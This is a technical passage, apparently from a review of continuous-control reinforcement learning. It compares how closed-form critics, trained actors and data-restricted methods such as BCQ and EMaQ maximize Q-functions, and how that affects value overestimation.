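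It is unclear how often real tasks look like this. An agent needs only one good action in each state, so a critic may lose little if it describes one good peak accurately and ignores the other, but it does harm if its fit mixes the two.

### Critics with several peaks

Two designs allow the Q-function to have many peaks and still give its maximum with little computation. In both, the network outputs a set of actions with a value for each, and a formula determines the values of all other actions.

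Asadi, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Radial-Basis Value Functions for Continuous Control*, call these actions centroids. Let aᵢ be the centroids and vᵢ their values. The critic of their algorithm, RBF-DQN, is a weighted average in which nearer centroids count for more:

Q(s, a) = Σ vᵢ exp(−β|a − aᵢ|) / Σ exp(−β|a − aᵢ|).

The agent computes Q at every centroid and picks the centroid with the highest value. When the action is one-dimensional, that value is the exact maximum of Q. Between neighboring centroids, Q moves steadily from one centroid's value to the other's, and beyond the outermost centroids it is constant, so no other action can have a higher value.

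With more dimensions, a peak can lie between centroids, but the gap between its value and the best centroid's value shrinks roughly as e^−β. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest vᵢ. In the proof by Asadi and colleagues, each centroid at distance d from the most valuable one adds at most Δ/(1 + e^(βd)) to the gap. At a distance of 1, that is 27% of Δ for β = 1 and 0.7% for β = 5. However, a large β makes the critic generalize poorly, because each action takes nearly the value of its closest centroid. Intermediate values of β usually worked best in the experiments, so the designer has to give up some exactness in the maximum to get a better fit.

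RBF-DQN clearly beat NAF and the input-convex critic on six simulated tasks, with 20 random seeds each. It was also competitive with DDPG, TD3 and SAC, whose actor outputs a probability distribution over actions. *Value-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Robotic Manipulation* (2021) later applied the algorithm to robot manipulation tasks with sparse rewards. Asadi and colleagues also used their critic in DDPG, keeping the actor but computing training targets with the best centroid, and this version outperformed ordinary DDPG. Better maximization in the targets may explain the improvement, but the new critic may also have contributed.

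Wire-fitting, a method from 1993, gives an exact maximum in any number of dimensions. Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025), in *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, revived it. The network outputs control points aᵢ with values yᵢ, the highest of which is y_max, and the critic is

Q(s, a) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (|a − aᵢ|² + c(y_max − yᵢ)).

All the weights are positive, so Q is a weighted average of the yᵢ and can't exceed y_max. As the action approaches the control point with the highest value, both terms in that point's denominator go to zero, so its weight grows without limit and Q reaches y_max. The maximum is therefore at that control point, and the agent finds it by picking the largest of the N values yᵢ. The constant c smooths the surface near the other control points, where Q need not equal yᵢ.

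In the gripper example, suppose the network outputs control points at −4, 0 and 5 centimeters, with values 0.6, 0 and 0.9, and let c = 1. The critic's value is then 0.59 at −4, 0.06 at 0, 0.85 at 4 and exactly 0.90 at 5. Three control points are enough to represent two objects with a gap between them.

A learner that can represent two peaks may still miss the better one. In the toy task, Lim and colleagues gave wire-fitting 100 control points, but it often settled on the worse action. They suspected that its exploration noise was the cause. On larger tasks, it did so poorly with 1,000 control points that they left it out of their plots.

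### From searching to fitting

Closed-form critics still amortize maximization. In NAF, μ(s) is the output of a network trained over many states, as an actor's action is, and the same is true of the centroids and control points in other closed-form critics. The amortization gap is zero because the critic is designed to have its maximum at an action the network outputs. Finding the action that is really best is still hard, but the difficulty is now in fitting the critic instead of searching it.

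NAF's training rule makes this concrete. When the agent has tried action a and the target is y, gradient descent on the squared error moves μ by an amount proportional to

(y − Q(s, a)) P (a − μ).

With a one-dimensional action, μ moves towards a if a did better than predicted and away from it if a did worse. An actor has a similar role, but it follows the critic's slope, whereas μ responds to prediction errors at actions the agent has tried. Like an actor, μ needs many small updates to reach a distant action. Each time μ moves, the critic's values for all other actions change too.

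In the earlier bound on the lost value, a closed-form critic sets the gap to zero, but a poor fit makes the critic errors larger. In the five-point parabola above, the critic overestimates the chosen action by about 0.86 and underestimates the best one by 0.77. These errors add up to a bound of 1.63, and the agent loses about 1.5.

### Q3C

Korkmaz and colleagues set out to fix the fitting. Their algorithm, Q3C, keeps the wire-fitting formula and adds the standard equipment of TD3, including exploration noise, lagged copies of the networks and the clipped double estimate. It also makes four changes to wire-fitting:

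- One network now proposes the control points, and a second computes a value for each. In the original design, a single network output actions and values side by side, so two nearly identical actions could get very different values.
- The formula uses only the k control points with the largest weights for the action in question, typically 10 out of 20. This doesn't affect the location of the maximum, and it stops distant points from distorting the values nearby.
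- An extra training loss, the average of 1/(distance + ε) over pairs of control points, with a small constant ε, pushes the points apart. Without it they tended to pile up at the edges of the action range.
- Inside the weights, the algorithm rescales the control values to between 0 and 1, so that c means the same thing in tasks with large and small rewards. It also lowers c gradually during training.

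The first change brings Q3C close to best-of-N, because one network proposes 20 actions and another scores them. The scoring network is unrestricted, so it might give a higher value to an action that the first network never proposes. The gap is zero for the interpolated critic, but not necessarily for the scoring network that supplies its values.

Korkmaz and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds, and the table gives the average final return. In the last three tasks, only actions inside certain ball-shaped regions have any effect, so nearby actions can have very different values and the value function has many peaks.

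| Task | TD3 | NAF | Wire-fitting | RBF-DQN | Q3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −145 | −252 | −352 | −144 | −160 |
| Swimmer | 301 | 21 | 314 | 92 | 316 |
| Hopper | 3,113 | 501 | 1,988 | 2,189 | 3,206 |
| BipedalWalker | 310 | −108 | 70 | 265 | 290 |
| Walker2d | 4,771 | 2,180 | 2,462 | 782 | 3,977 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,985 | 3,532 | 7,546 | 6,176 | 9,469 |
| Ant | 5,168 | −18 | 1,155 | 1,674 | 3,698 |
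| InvertedPendulumBox | 783 | 910 | 386 | 862 | 1,000 |
| HalfCheetahBox | 2,277 | 4,867 | −2,140 | 2,238 | 4,358 |
| HopperBox | 1,407 | 462 | 170 | 1,641 | 1,974 |

On the seven standard tasks, Q3C beat the other closed-form critics almost everywhere and came close to TD3 on most, though TD3 had the higher average on five. TD3's lead on Ant, a four-legged robot with eight action dimensions, is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The number of action dimensions can't fully explain that lead, because in a preliminary test Q3C matched TD3 at hammering with a simulated hand that has 26 action dimensions.

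The comparison with plain wire-fitting is the most informative. Both methods maximize their own critics exactly, so better maximization can't explain why Q3C scored more than three times as high on Ant. The difference must come from how the methods learn. Korkmaz and colleagues removed Q3C's changes one at a time, and removing the loss term that spreads out the control points hurt performance most. Without it, Q3C's score fell from 9,469 to 5,283 on HalfCheetah and from 290 to −68 on BipedalWalker, below plain wire-fitting on both.

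Q3C had a higher average than TD3 on all three restricted tasks, as one would expect if TD3's actor climbs to the nearest peak and stays there. But Korkmaz and colleagues had made two of these tasks harder than in earlier work by shrinking the permitted regions, and the results varied widely between seeds. On HopperBox, Q3C's lead over TD3 was only about one standard error.

NAF had the highest average on HalfCheetahBox, although its critic allows only one peak and the task should have many. NAF's lead over Q3C could be due to chance, but even a tie counts against the argument that such tasks need a critic with many peaks. Korkmaz and colleagues suggest that a quadratic critic may be good enough for this task.

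Other methods that train actors can succeed on the restricted tasks where TD3 has trouble. In a separate comparison with five seeds, Korkmaz and colleagues measured how long each method took to reach a target score. TD3 missed the target on all three restricted tasks, but SAC reached it on all three, though more slowly than Q3C. On HalfCheetahBox, Q3C took 4 hours and SAC took 6.6, while PPO, which trains an actor without a Q-function, took 1. Removing the actor did not make Q3C faster on standard tasks. It needed 58 minutes on Hopper, compared with 33 for TD3, because the interpolation also takes time.

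### False peaks

A restricted form might also leave fewer inflated values for the maximizer to find, an advantage separate from the computation it saves in searching. A NAF critic has exactly one peak, so it can't have a spurious second one elsewhere in the action range. A wire-fitting critic can't rise above its highest control value between control points, whereas an ordinary network can take any value between the actions in its data.

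But the one remaining peak can be false. In the toy task, the restriction put the peak at an action where an accurate critic would have had a valley. A parabola can also peak outside the range of the data. Suppose actions can range from −10 to 10, but the data contain only 0, 1 and 2, with true values of 0, 0.5 and 0.9. Exactly one parabola passes through all three points, and it peaks at 5.5, with a value of 1.51. The agent will therefore choose an action far from any it has tried, even though the data contain no noise and the fit is perfect.

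The learner needs data from both sides of the peak to place it correctly. Results from Gu and colleagues are consistent with this. When they added good trajectories from a planner to NAF's data, the improvement was often small, even when the planner had a perfect model of the task. Their explanation is that the learner must also experience bad actions to know which actions are better.

Control points have a similar weakness. The spreading loss in Q3C pushes them across the whole action range, including parts with little data. The scoring network can overvalue a control point there as easily as any other critic, and the agent will choose that point if its value is the highest. Because the formula leaves out distant control points, data elsewhere in the range may do little to correct the mistake. The mistake is most likely to last when the agent learns only from stored data.

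Korkmaz and colleagues are more hopeful about stored data. They suggest that the limits on interpolation "may offer natural mitigation against overestimation", but leave this for future work. Q3C also keeps TD3's clipped double estimate, so its results don't show whether the critic's form alone would be enough to control overestimation. The evaluation covers returns, running times and plots of learned critics. It doesn't include a comparison of the critic's values with the returns the agent obtained, which Fujimoto and colleagues made for DDPG.

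RBF-DQN offers a hint, because it competed with TD3 in the tests by Asadi and colleagues without using a clipped double estimate. In the later ten-seed comparison, however, it trailed TD3 on six of the seven standard tasks, and neither set of scores measures how much it overestimated returns. A direct test would train a restricted and an unrestricted critic on the same stored data, then compare each critic's value for its chosen action with the actual return from that action.

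## The case for a trained actor, and the claim that its weakness protects it

Most agents with continuous actions leave the critic unrestricted and train an actor to maximize it. The original reason was speed, since running a trained network once is much faster than searching for the best action. Later researchers added that an actor maximizes imperfectly, so it may miss some of the critic's errors. The speed advantage is easy to confirm, but how much protection imperfect maximization gives depends on what the errors look like, and ordinary actors clearly do find some of them.

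### Climbing the critic's slope

An actor is a function μ(s) whose output depends on adjustable parameters θ, the weights of its network. Silver, Lever and colleagues (2014), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Algorithms*, worked out how to adjust them. They considered a global maximization at every step problematic when actions are continuous, and proposed moving the actor a little way uphill instead. By the chain rule, the parameters affect the critic's value in a state as follows:

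∇θ Q(s, μ(s)) = ∇θ μ(s) × ∇ₐ Q(s, a), at a = μ(s).

Here ∇θ is the slope with respect to the parameters and ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action. The first factor gives the effect of each parameter on the action, and the second gives the direction the action should move. The algorithm averages their product over a batch of states and adds a small multiple of the average to θ.

Suppose the actor has one parameter, θ = 0.5, and outputs the action θs in state s. In state 2 it outputs 1. If the critic's value there is −(a − 3)², its slope at a = 1 is 4. Each unit of θ moves the action by 2, so the gradient with respect to θ is 4 × 2 = 8. With a step size of 0.01, θ rises to 0.58 and the action to 1.16, closer to 3, where the critic's value is highest. The same step also moves the action in state −1 from −0.5 to −0.58, whether or not that raises the critic's value there.

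Silver and colleagues proved that the product, averaged over the states the agent visits, is exactly the gradient of the expected return. The update therefore needs no correction, even though changing the actor also changes which states the agent visits. Researchers had previously believed that this gradient did not exist, or that computing it required a model of the environment.

However, the proof uses the true values. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that with a learned critic in their place, the update may not even be in a direction that increases true value. They give conditions under which the substitution does no harm, but the unrestricted networks in DDPG and its successors aren't guaranteed to meet them.

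### What replaces the maximum in the training target

DDPG, TD3 and SAC all put the actor's action into the training target where Q-learning has a maximum. With μ′ and Q′ for lagged copies of the actor and critic, the targets are:

- DDPG: y = r + γ Q′(s′, μ′(s′))
- TD3: y = r + γ min(Q′₁(s′, a′), Q′₂(s′, a′)), with a′ = μ′(s′) + noise
- SAC: y = r + γ [Q′(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)], with a′ drawn from the actor's distribution π

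TD3's noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, clipped to ±0.5. In SAC, the extra term is a bonus for randomness, since −log π is large for actions the actor rarely chooses. The constant α, called the temperature, sets the bonus's size. Later versions of SAC also use the smaller of two critics' values.

SAC trains its actor to match a distribution proportional to exp(Q/α) as closely as it can, rather than to maximize the critic exactly (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*). If two actions have critic values of 1.0 and 0.9, this distribution makes the first 2.7 times as likely as the second at α = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely at α = 0.01. As α goes to zero, the distribution concentrates on the action with the highest critic value. The algorithm adjusts α during training to keep the actor's randomness near a chosen level.

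The actor's update still follows the critic's slope. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), which introduced the algorithm of that name, writes the random action as a function of the state and a separate random draw, so the critic's slope can pass back to the actor's parameters, as in DDPG.

DDPG's target is therefore the Q-learning target minus γ times the actor's optimization gap. If the gap is g in every state, it compounds as a bias does, and the critic's values settle γg/(1 − γ) lower than they would with a perfect maximizer. At γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.01 lowers them by 0.99. This counteracts the upward bias of the maximum, but the reduction is the same whether the value the actor missed was real or an estimation error.

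### Why actors are cheap

*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) describes DDPG, TD3 and SAC as using one network to solve many related maximization problems. DDPG and TD3 choose the weights θ of the actor μ to maximize the average of Q(s, μ(s)) over many states. Training stores what it finds in those weights, whereas a search computes an answer for one state and then discards its work.

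A trained actor can be about 1,000 times faster than maximizing the critic from scratch. Amos measured this difference for a simulated humanoid robot with 17 joint torques, comparing a trained actor with Adam, a standard gradient method, on the same trained critic. The actor took 0.65 milliseconds for a batch of 1,000 states. A short search that starts from a good guess would narrow the difference, but it would still matter for an agent that needs a maximizing action for every training target.

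The inventors of these methods also justified them by the computation they save. Silver and colleagues called following the slope "computationally attractive", and Lillicrap and colleagues wrote that optimizing the action at every step was "too slow to be practical" with large networks. Lillicrap and colleagues knew that Q-learning tends to overestimate, and they compared DDPG's critic values with the returns in test episodes. The estimates were accurate and had no systematic bias on simple tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. They were worse on harder tasks, though the agent still learned good behavior. Lillicrap and colleagues didn't present the actor as a protection against overestimation.

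### The later argument from weakness

Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, ask why researchers rarely replace ordinary actors with more powerful optimizers. They answer that "part of the issue stems from value overestimation". A more flexible optimizer exploits the critic's uncertainty further. It also changes the agent's behavior faster, so the critic has to estimate a quantity that keeps changing. They say the problem affects any improved optimizer, and they saw it with their own, a network that refines each action in several steps.

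Amos also warns that a better optimizer can "exploit optimistic inaccuracies in the value network" and produce worse behavior on the real system. The critic in the humanoid comparison is a neural network, so it is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make a network's output badly wrong. Amos thinks that maximizing the critic directly would very likely find actions that the critic overrates. The speed test scores actions only by the critic's values, so it can't detect this problem.

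Amos notes that even an ordinary actor can maximize the critic too much early in training, and that stronger optimizers make this worse. A poor maximizer may even be useful at that stage, because the agent then tries a wider range of actions.

TD3 comes closest to weakening an actor on purpose. It updates the actor once for every two updates of the critic. Fujimoto and colleagues wanted the critic's errors to shrink before the actor responded to them, and expected the less frequent updates to be better. They thought a longer delay would limit the errors further, but that training the actor too little "would cripple learning".

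The noise in TD3's target has a related purpose. Fujimoto and colleagues were concerned that an actor with a single fixed output per state can overfit to narrow peaks in the critic. The noise makes the target reflect the average value over a small neighborhood of actions, so a high value at one isolated action has little effect. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on TD3, gives the same explanation but describes the harm as poor exploration.

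SAC's randomness also makes the maximization less exact. Haarnoja and colleagues wanted the randomness mainly for exploration and stability, but they also cite Ziebart's earlier argument that such policies are robust to estimation errors. In all these cases, researchers had a particular reason to slow the actor or make its maximization less exact. They did not replace a maximizer that worked well with a worse one for safety.

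### How weakness might help

An actor moves locally, so it can reach a false peak only if the critic's values rise all the way there from its current action. When the agent collects its own data, it executes the actor's actions with some noise, so the critic is also trained on actions near the actor's output. TD3 uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which keeps most of its recent data close to that output. The critic's errors there are likely to be smaller than its errors at distant actions, which a global search would also consider.

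The actor also uses one set of weights for many states, so the critic's errors in different states can cancel during training. Suppose changing a parameter shifts the action equally in 100 states, and the errors in the critic's slope are independent across those states, with standard deviation σ. The error in the average slope then has standard deviation σ/10, while averaging doesn't shrink any true slope that the states share. A search in a single state can't average out errors this way. But a critic network tends to make similar errors in similar states, and those don't cancel. The actor may also be flexible enough to fit errors in individual states, since the networks of Lillicrap and colleagues had about 130,000 parameters even for tasks with simple inputs.

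Finally, the actor changes slowly. In DDPG its learning rate is a tenth of the critic's, and the lagged copy that supplies a′ moves only 0.1% of the way towards the current actor at each update, so it needs about 700 updates to close half the distance. Lillicrap and colleagues chose this slow copying to stabilize learning, and accepted that it might delay the spread of correct values. Because the actor changes slowly, a brief error in the critic may also disappear before the actor has moved far towards it, though the actor will eventually move towards an error that persists.

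The actor's slowness also has a drawback. According to Fujimoto and colleagues, it is why Double DQN's remedy, which uses an older copy of the critic, helps little with an actor.

### A narrow error and a broad one

An artificial example shows how much protection local movement can give. Let actions range from −1 to 1, and let the true value of action a be 1 − a², so the best action is 0, with a value of 1. The critic is correct except between 0.89 and 0.91, where it overestimates the value by 1.5. At a = 0.9, the critic's value is 1.69 and the true value is 0.19.

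If best-of-N draws its candidates uniformly from the whole range, each has a 1% chance of landing on the false peak. The search selects the false peak if any candidate lands on it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ.

| Candidates N | Chance of hitting the false peak | Average critic value of the choice | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.05 | 0.91 |
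| 64 | 47% | 1.33 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 99% | 1.70 | 0.21 |

The critic value of the chosen action rises with every increase in N. The true value rises at first, because more candidates give a better chance that one of them lands near 0. It peaks at about 0.92 with six or seven candidates, then falls. With 64 candidates, the agent does slightly worse than it would by picking an action at random.

The harm would be greater in training targets. If every state had such a peak and the critic never corrected it, taking the best of 500 sampled actions would add a bias of about 0.70 per step, which accumulates to roughly 69 at γ = 0.99. Taking the best of 10 would add about 0.05 per step, which accumulates to about 5.

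An actor that starts at 0 never reaches the false peak, because the critic's slope at 0 is zero. If it starts anywhere else below 0.89, the slope leads it to 0. In both cases the actor earns nearly the full value of 1. Its optimization gap is still about 0.7, which would look like a serious failure if the critic's values were correct.

The false peak's vertical sides make the example especially favorable to the actor. A real critic is continuous, so the peak would have sloping sides, and an actor that started on a slope would climb to the top. TD3's noise would still reduce the error in the target. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 around a = 0.9 lands in the false interval only 4% of the time, so the peak would add an average of 0.06 to the target instead of 1.5.

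A broad error gives the opposite result. Suppose the critic adds 1.5a over the whole range, making its value 1 − a² + 1.5a. The critic now peaks at a = 0.75, where its value is 1.56 but the true value is only 0.44. Because the peak is smooth and there is only one, every competent maximizer finds it. An actor that starts at 0 and takes gradient steps of size 0.1 reaches 0.50 after five steps, where the true value is still 0.75. After 20 steps it reaches 0.74, where the true value is almost as low as at the critic's peak. The actor's slowness therefore helps only if further training corrects the critic in the meantime.

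So an actor's weakness protects it from errors that are narrow, distant or brief, but does little against errors that are broad and lasting. It is hard to say which kind dominates in real critics. Networks generalize between similar actions, which favors broad errors, but adversarial examples suggest that narrow ones occur too, especially with many action dimensions.

The same weakness also makes the actor miss good actions. If the narrow peak in the example were real, the actor would earn 1 when 1.7 was available, and actors do get stuck at poor local peaks. Amos points out a related problem in safety-critical systems, where a designer may rely on the critic to give dangerous actions low values. This prevents accidents only if the actor maximizes the critic properly.

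### Ordinary actors already find errors

The main objection to the protection argument is that critics trained with ordinary actors still overestimate. The proof by Fujimoto and colleagues compares two small updates of the actor, equal in size. One follows the slope of the critic and leads to action a₁, and the other follows the slope of the true value and leads to action a₂. On average over states,

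Q(s, a₁) ≥ Q(s, a₂) ≥ T(s, a₂) ≥ T(s, a₁).

The first inequality holds because a small step up the critic's slope raises the critic's value at least as much as any other step of that size. The last holds for the same reason, applied to the true value. The middle one is the assumption that the critic doesn't underestimate a₂ on average. Together they imply that the critic's average value for a₁, the action the actor moves to, is at least as high as the average true value.

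The result holds for arbitrarily small steps, so it applies even to a very weak maximizer. However, it allows the overestimation to be zero, and it doesn't imply that a small step causes as much overestimation as a thorough search. Fujimoto and colleagues say that the effect of one update may be minimal, but they are concerned that it builds up over many updates as the actor and critic train on each other's mistakes.

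"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" measured DDPG's overestimation on Hopper and Walker2d over a million training steps. At intervals, it compared the critic's average value over 10,000 states with the average discounted return from running the current actor for 1,000 episodes from stored states. Because the returns come from the same actor, the excess can't come from the actor's failure to find the best actions. The clipped double estimate greatly reduced the excess. The paper plots these results but doesn't put a number on the excess.

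These results are compatible with the accurate estimates that Lillicrap and colleagues found on simple tasks, because the critic may have few errors there for any maximizer to find.

Another experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues separates the actor's effect on stability from the critic's. On Hopper, they trained critics with slow-moving lagged copies, faster ones, or none. When the actor stayed fixed, the critic's values fluctuated more without lagged copies but settled at similar levels. When the actor kept learning from the current critic, the values diverged wildly with fast-moving copies. An ordinary actor therefore maximizes strongly enough to destabilize its critic.

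This experiment also offers some support for the protection argument, because the agent that did no maximizing was the stable one. But it compares using an actor to using no maximizer, so it doesn't directly test whether a search would have made the divergence worse.

TD3's scores give an idea of how much protection actors need beyond their own weakness. Fujimoto and colleagues removed one component at a time and averaged the final returns over ten runs:

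| Task | Full TD3 | Without clipped double estimate | Without delayed actor updates | Without noise in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,591 | 8,988 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 2,407 | 2,393 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 4,696 | 4,034 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 3,754 | 4,155 |

Without the clipped double estimate, the score fell by 80% on Ant and by more than 40% on Hopper and Walker2d, but rose slightly on HalfCheetah. The actor was still local, shared between states, slow and surrounded by noise, but these weaknesses were not enough to protect it on the first three tasks. Overestimation may not explain the whole difference, because taking the smaller of two values also steers the agent away from states where the critics' estimates are uncertain.

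The delay, which comes closest to deliberately weakening the actor, had a less consistent effect. It helped considerably on Hopper and somewhat on Ant, and made almost no difference on the other two tasks. When Fujimoto and colleagues added only the delay to their retuned DDPG, the score on Hopper rose from 1,062 to 1,465, but the score on HalfCheetah fell from 8,401 to 7,589. Adding only the clipped double estimate had much larger effects in both directions, raising the score on Ant from 564 to 3,819 and lowering the score on HalfCheetah from 8,401 to 6,470.

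Correcting the critic therefore helped more on the worst-affected tasks than slowing the actor. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) proposes a variant of TD3 with three critics to reduce the underestimation that this correction can cause. When the values are already too low, there is little overestimation for a weak actor to offset, and its optimization gap lowers the training targets further.

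## The case for maximizing only over actions that resemble the data

An actor often stays near actions the agent has tried, but nothing in its training forces it to. A designer can enforce this by restricting the maximizer to actions that resemble those in the data. The argument for doing so is that which actions the agent compares matters more than how thoroughly it maximizes over them. A critic's errors are likely to be worst where it has no data, so a thorough search among familiar actions may be safer than a few gradient steps towards unfamiliar ones.

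### Why a fixed dataset preserves errors

Restricting maximization to actions that resemble the data matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. The agent never tries the actions its critic overvalues, so the overestimates go uncorrected and keep entering the training targets.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, 2018) call the critic's mistakes about unfamiliar actions extrapolation error. They trained DDPG offline on three datasets from the simulated robot Hopper. The first contained everything an earlier DDPG agent had experienced over a million steps with a lot of exploration noise, and the second contained a million transitions from a trained expert. For the third, they trained two DDPG agents side by side on identical data, but only one chose the actions.

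The offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data in all three cases, and its critic values were unstable or diverged. The side-by-side experiment is the most striking because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. The offline agent still did worse in every trial, while the acting agent's values remained stable. With the expert's data, the critic overvalued actions the expert never took, so the offline agent soon switched to them and failed to learn.

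These results are also evidence against relying on a weak actor to avoid the critic's false peaks, because without new data the critic may not improve before the actor reaches one.

### How BCQ chooses its candidates

If there are only finitely many states and actions, the remedy is simply to take the maximum in the training target only over actions that appear in the dataset for the next state. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that if the environment is deterministic and the data consist of complete trajectories, Q-learning with this restriction finds the best policy that stays within the data. From any state in the dataset, that policy does at least as well as the one that collected the data.

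With continuous states, the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice, so it has to generalize about which actions are typical. Their algorithm, BCQ, does this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data. To choose an action, BCQ does the following:

1. The VAE proposes n actions for the current state.
2. A small actor adjusts each proposal to raise its critic value, by at most Φ in each dimension.
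3. The agent takes the adjusted action with the highest critic value.

The same procedure chooses a′ for the training targets. There, BCQ scores each candidate with a weighted average of two critics' values, with more weight on the smaller one. Putting all the weight on the smaller value would give TD3's clipped double estimate.

The settings n and Φ determine how closely BCQ imitates the data. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ copies the policy that collected the data. As n grows and Φ approaches the full width of the action range, it becomes ordinary Q-learning.

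BCQ was the only method in the study that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task, and its critic values were stable. Plain imitation outperformed it only on expert data. In one test, the data came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and added heavy noise to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this noisy expert after training on only 100,000 transitions.

An agent restricted to a demonstrator's actions can do much better than the demonstrator because it can pick the best one in every state. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the demonstrator independently chooses the right action half the time at each step, so it completes the task in 0.1% of attempts. An agent that samples five of the demonstrator's actions at each step and uses an accurate critic to choose among them finds the right one 97% of the time, so it completes the task in 73% of attempts.

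Maximizing only over actions that resemble the data works only if the data contain useful alternatives. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when a single policy had collected all the data, existing offline methods failed to outperform that policy, possibly because such data contain few different actions to compare in similar states.

### The expected maximum of N actions

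Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2021) simplified BCQ in *EMaQ* by removing the small actor. They reasoned that adjusting the proposals would be unnecessary with an accurate generative model and enough samples. The resulting method is best-of-N over samples from the generative model, and only N controls how hard the agent maximizes.

Let μ be the distribution of the dataset's actions in a given state. EMaQ's training target is, on average,

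y = r + γ E[max(Q(s′, a₁), …, Q(s′, a_N))], with a₁, …, a_N drawn independently from μ.

With N = 1 there is only one candidate, so the target uses the average value of μ's actions and the critic learns the value of the policy that collected the data. As N grows, the candidates become almost certain to include one of the best actions in μ's support, the set of actions it can produce, and the target approaches that of Q-learning restricted to this support.

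In the finite case with exact updates, repeatedly applying this target makes all starting critics converge to the same values. If two critics score the same N candidates, their maxima differ by at most their largest difference on any single action, and the target multiplies that difference by γ, so each update brings the critics closer together. The values they converge to are the true returns of the policy that draws N actions and takes the best one, so the final critic doesn't overestimate.

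Ghasemipour and colleagues also proved that under these conditions a larger N never makes the policy worse. If returns fall in practice as N grows, the cause must be something outside the theory, such as critic error, a generative model that doesn't match the data, or unfinished training.

A case with three actions illustrates the effect of N. Let μ propose A, B and C with probabilities 70%, 25% and 5%, and let their critic values be 1, 2 and 3. The best of N draws is A only if every draw is A, which has probability 0.7ᴺ. No draw is C with probability 0.95ᴺ. The expected maximum is therefore

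1 × 0.7ᴺ + 2 × (0.95ᴺ − 0.7ᴺ) + 3 × (1 − 0.95ᴺ) = 3 − 0.95ᴺ − 0.7ᴺ.

If the critic is right, this is also the average true value of the agent's choice. The last column below shows the average true value if the critic is wrong about C and C is actually worth 0.

| N | Chance that C is a candidate | Average critic value | Average true value if C is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.35 | 1.20 |
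| 5 | 23% | 2.06 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 40% | 2.37 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 72% | 2.72 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.99 | 0.01 |

A small N gives up much of C's value if the critic is right about C, and avoids much of the harm if the critic is wrong. The two cases can't be told apart from the critic's values, so a designer who chooses N is guessing how often the critic is right about rare actions.

### EMaQ's sweeps over N

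EMaQ is unusually good for studying the strength of maximization because a designer can change N and leave everything else alone. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried N = 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400, using the same N in the training targets and when the finished agent acted. The tasks were three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, with four datasets each:

- *random*: a million transitions from an agent acting at random
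- *medium*: a million transitions from a half-trained SAC agent
- *mixed*: everything the half-trained agent had experienced during its training
- *medium-expert*: the medium data plus a million transitions from a fully trained agent

The generative model divided each action dimension into 40 intervals and sampled the dimensions one after another. Eight critics scored the candidates, and the agent used the smallest of their values.

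Most of the improvement came at small N. In almost every setting, N = 5 already did much better than imitating the data. On HalfCheetah's random data, picking the best of five random actions at each step raised the return from about 0 to about 2,000.

Beyond N = 5, the results differed between datasets. In some settings, returns kept rising with N, as the theory predicts, and in others they were erratic. On the medium-expert data, returns were strong at small N and tended to fall as N grew. Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest that errors in the critic may be to blame, but they also found that the three robots had different problems:

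- HalfCheetah learned more slowly with large N and was still improving when training stopped.
- Hopper's poor results at high N largely disappeared when they increased the number of transitions per update from 100 to 256.
- Walker's return rose to a high level and then collapsed. The same happened with BCQ and with most settings of BEAR, another method that keeps the agent close to the data.

Only Walker's collapse looks like runaway overestimation, and a large N may not have caused it, since other methods also collapsed. So the sweep is weaker evidence against strong maximization than it appears from the falling returns.

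A second group of experiments covered harder tasks, including a robot arm in a kitchen, a four-legged robot in a maze and a simulated hand manipulating a pen. N was again the same during training and when acting. Scores run from 0 to 100, and each method's score is for its best setting.

| Task | Values of N tried | Best N | Imitation | BCQ | EMaQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, complete | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 64 | 27.2 | 26.5 | 36.9 |
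| Kitchen, partial | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 8 | 46.2 | 69.3 | 74.6 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 8 | 52.5 | 65.5 | 70.8 |
| Small maze | 50, 100, 150, 200 | 100 | 59.0 | 25.5 | 91.0 |
| Small maze, diverse | 50, 100, 150, 200 | 50 | 58.8 | 68.0 | 94.0 |
| Pen | 16, 32, 64, 128 | 128 | 24.5 | 43.8 | 27.9 |

On two kitchen tasks, EMaQ earned a higher return with N = 8 candidates than with 16, 32 or 64. The paper gives scores only for the best N, so the differences could be small. On the medium and large mazes, EMaQ scored zero at every N.

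These sweeps have other limits as a test of maximizer strength. They don't compare critic values with actual returns, so it is unclear whether a larger N increased overestimation. Because N changed in both training and acting at the same time, a fall in return could have come from worse training targets or from worse choices by the finished agent. Taking the smallest of eight critics' values may also have hidden any harm that would appear with a single critic.

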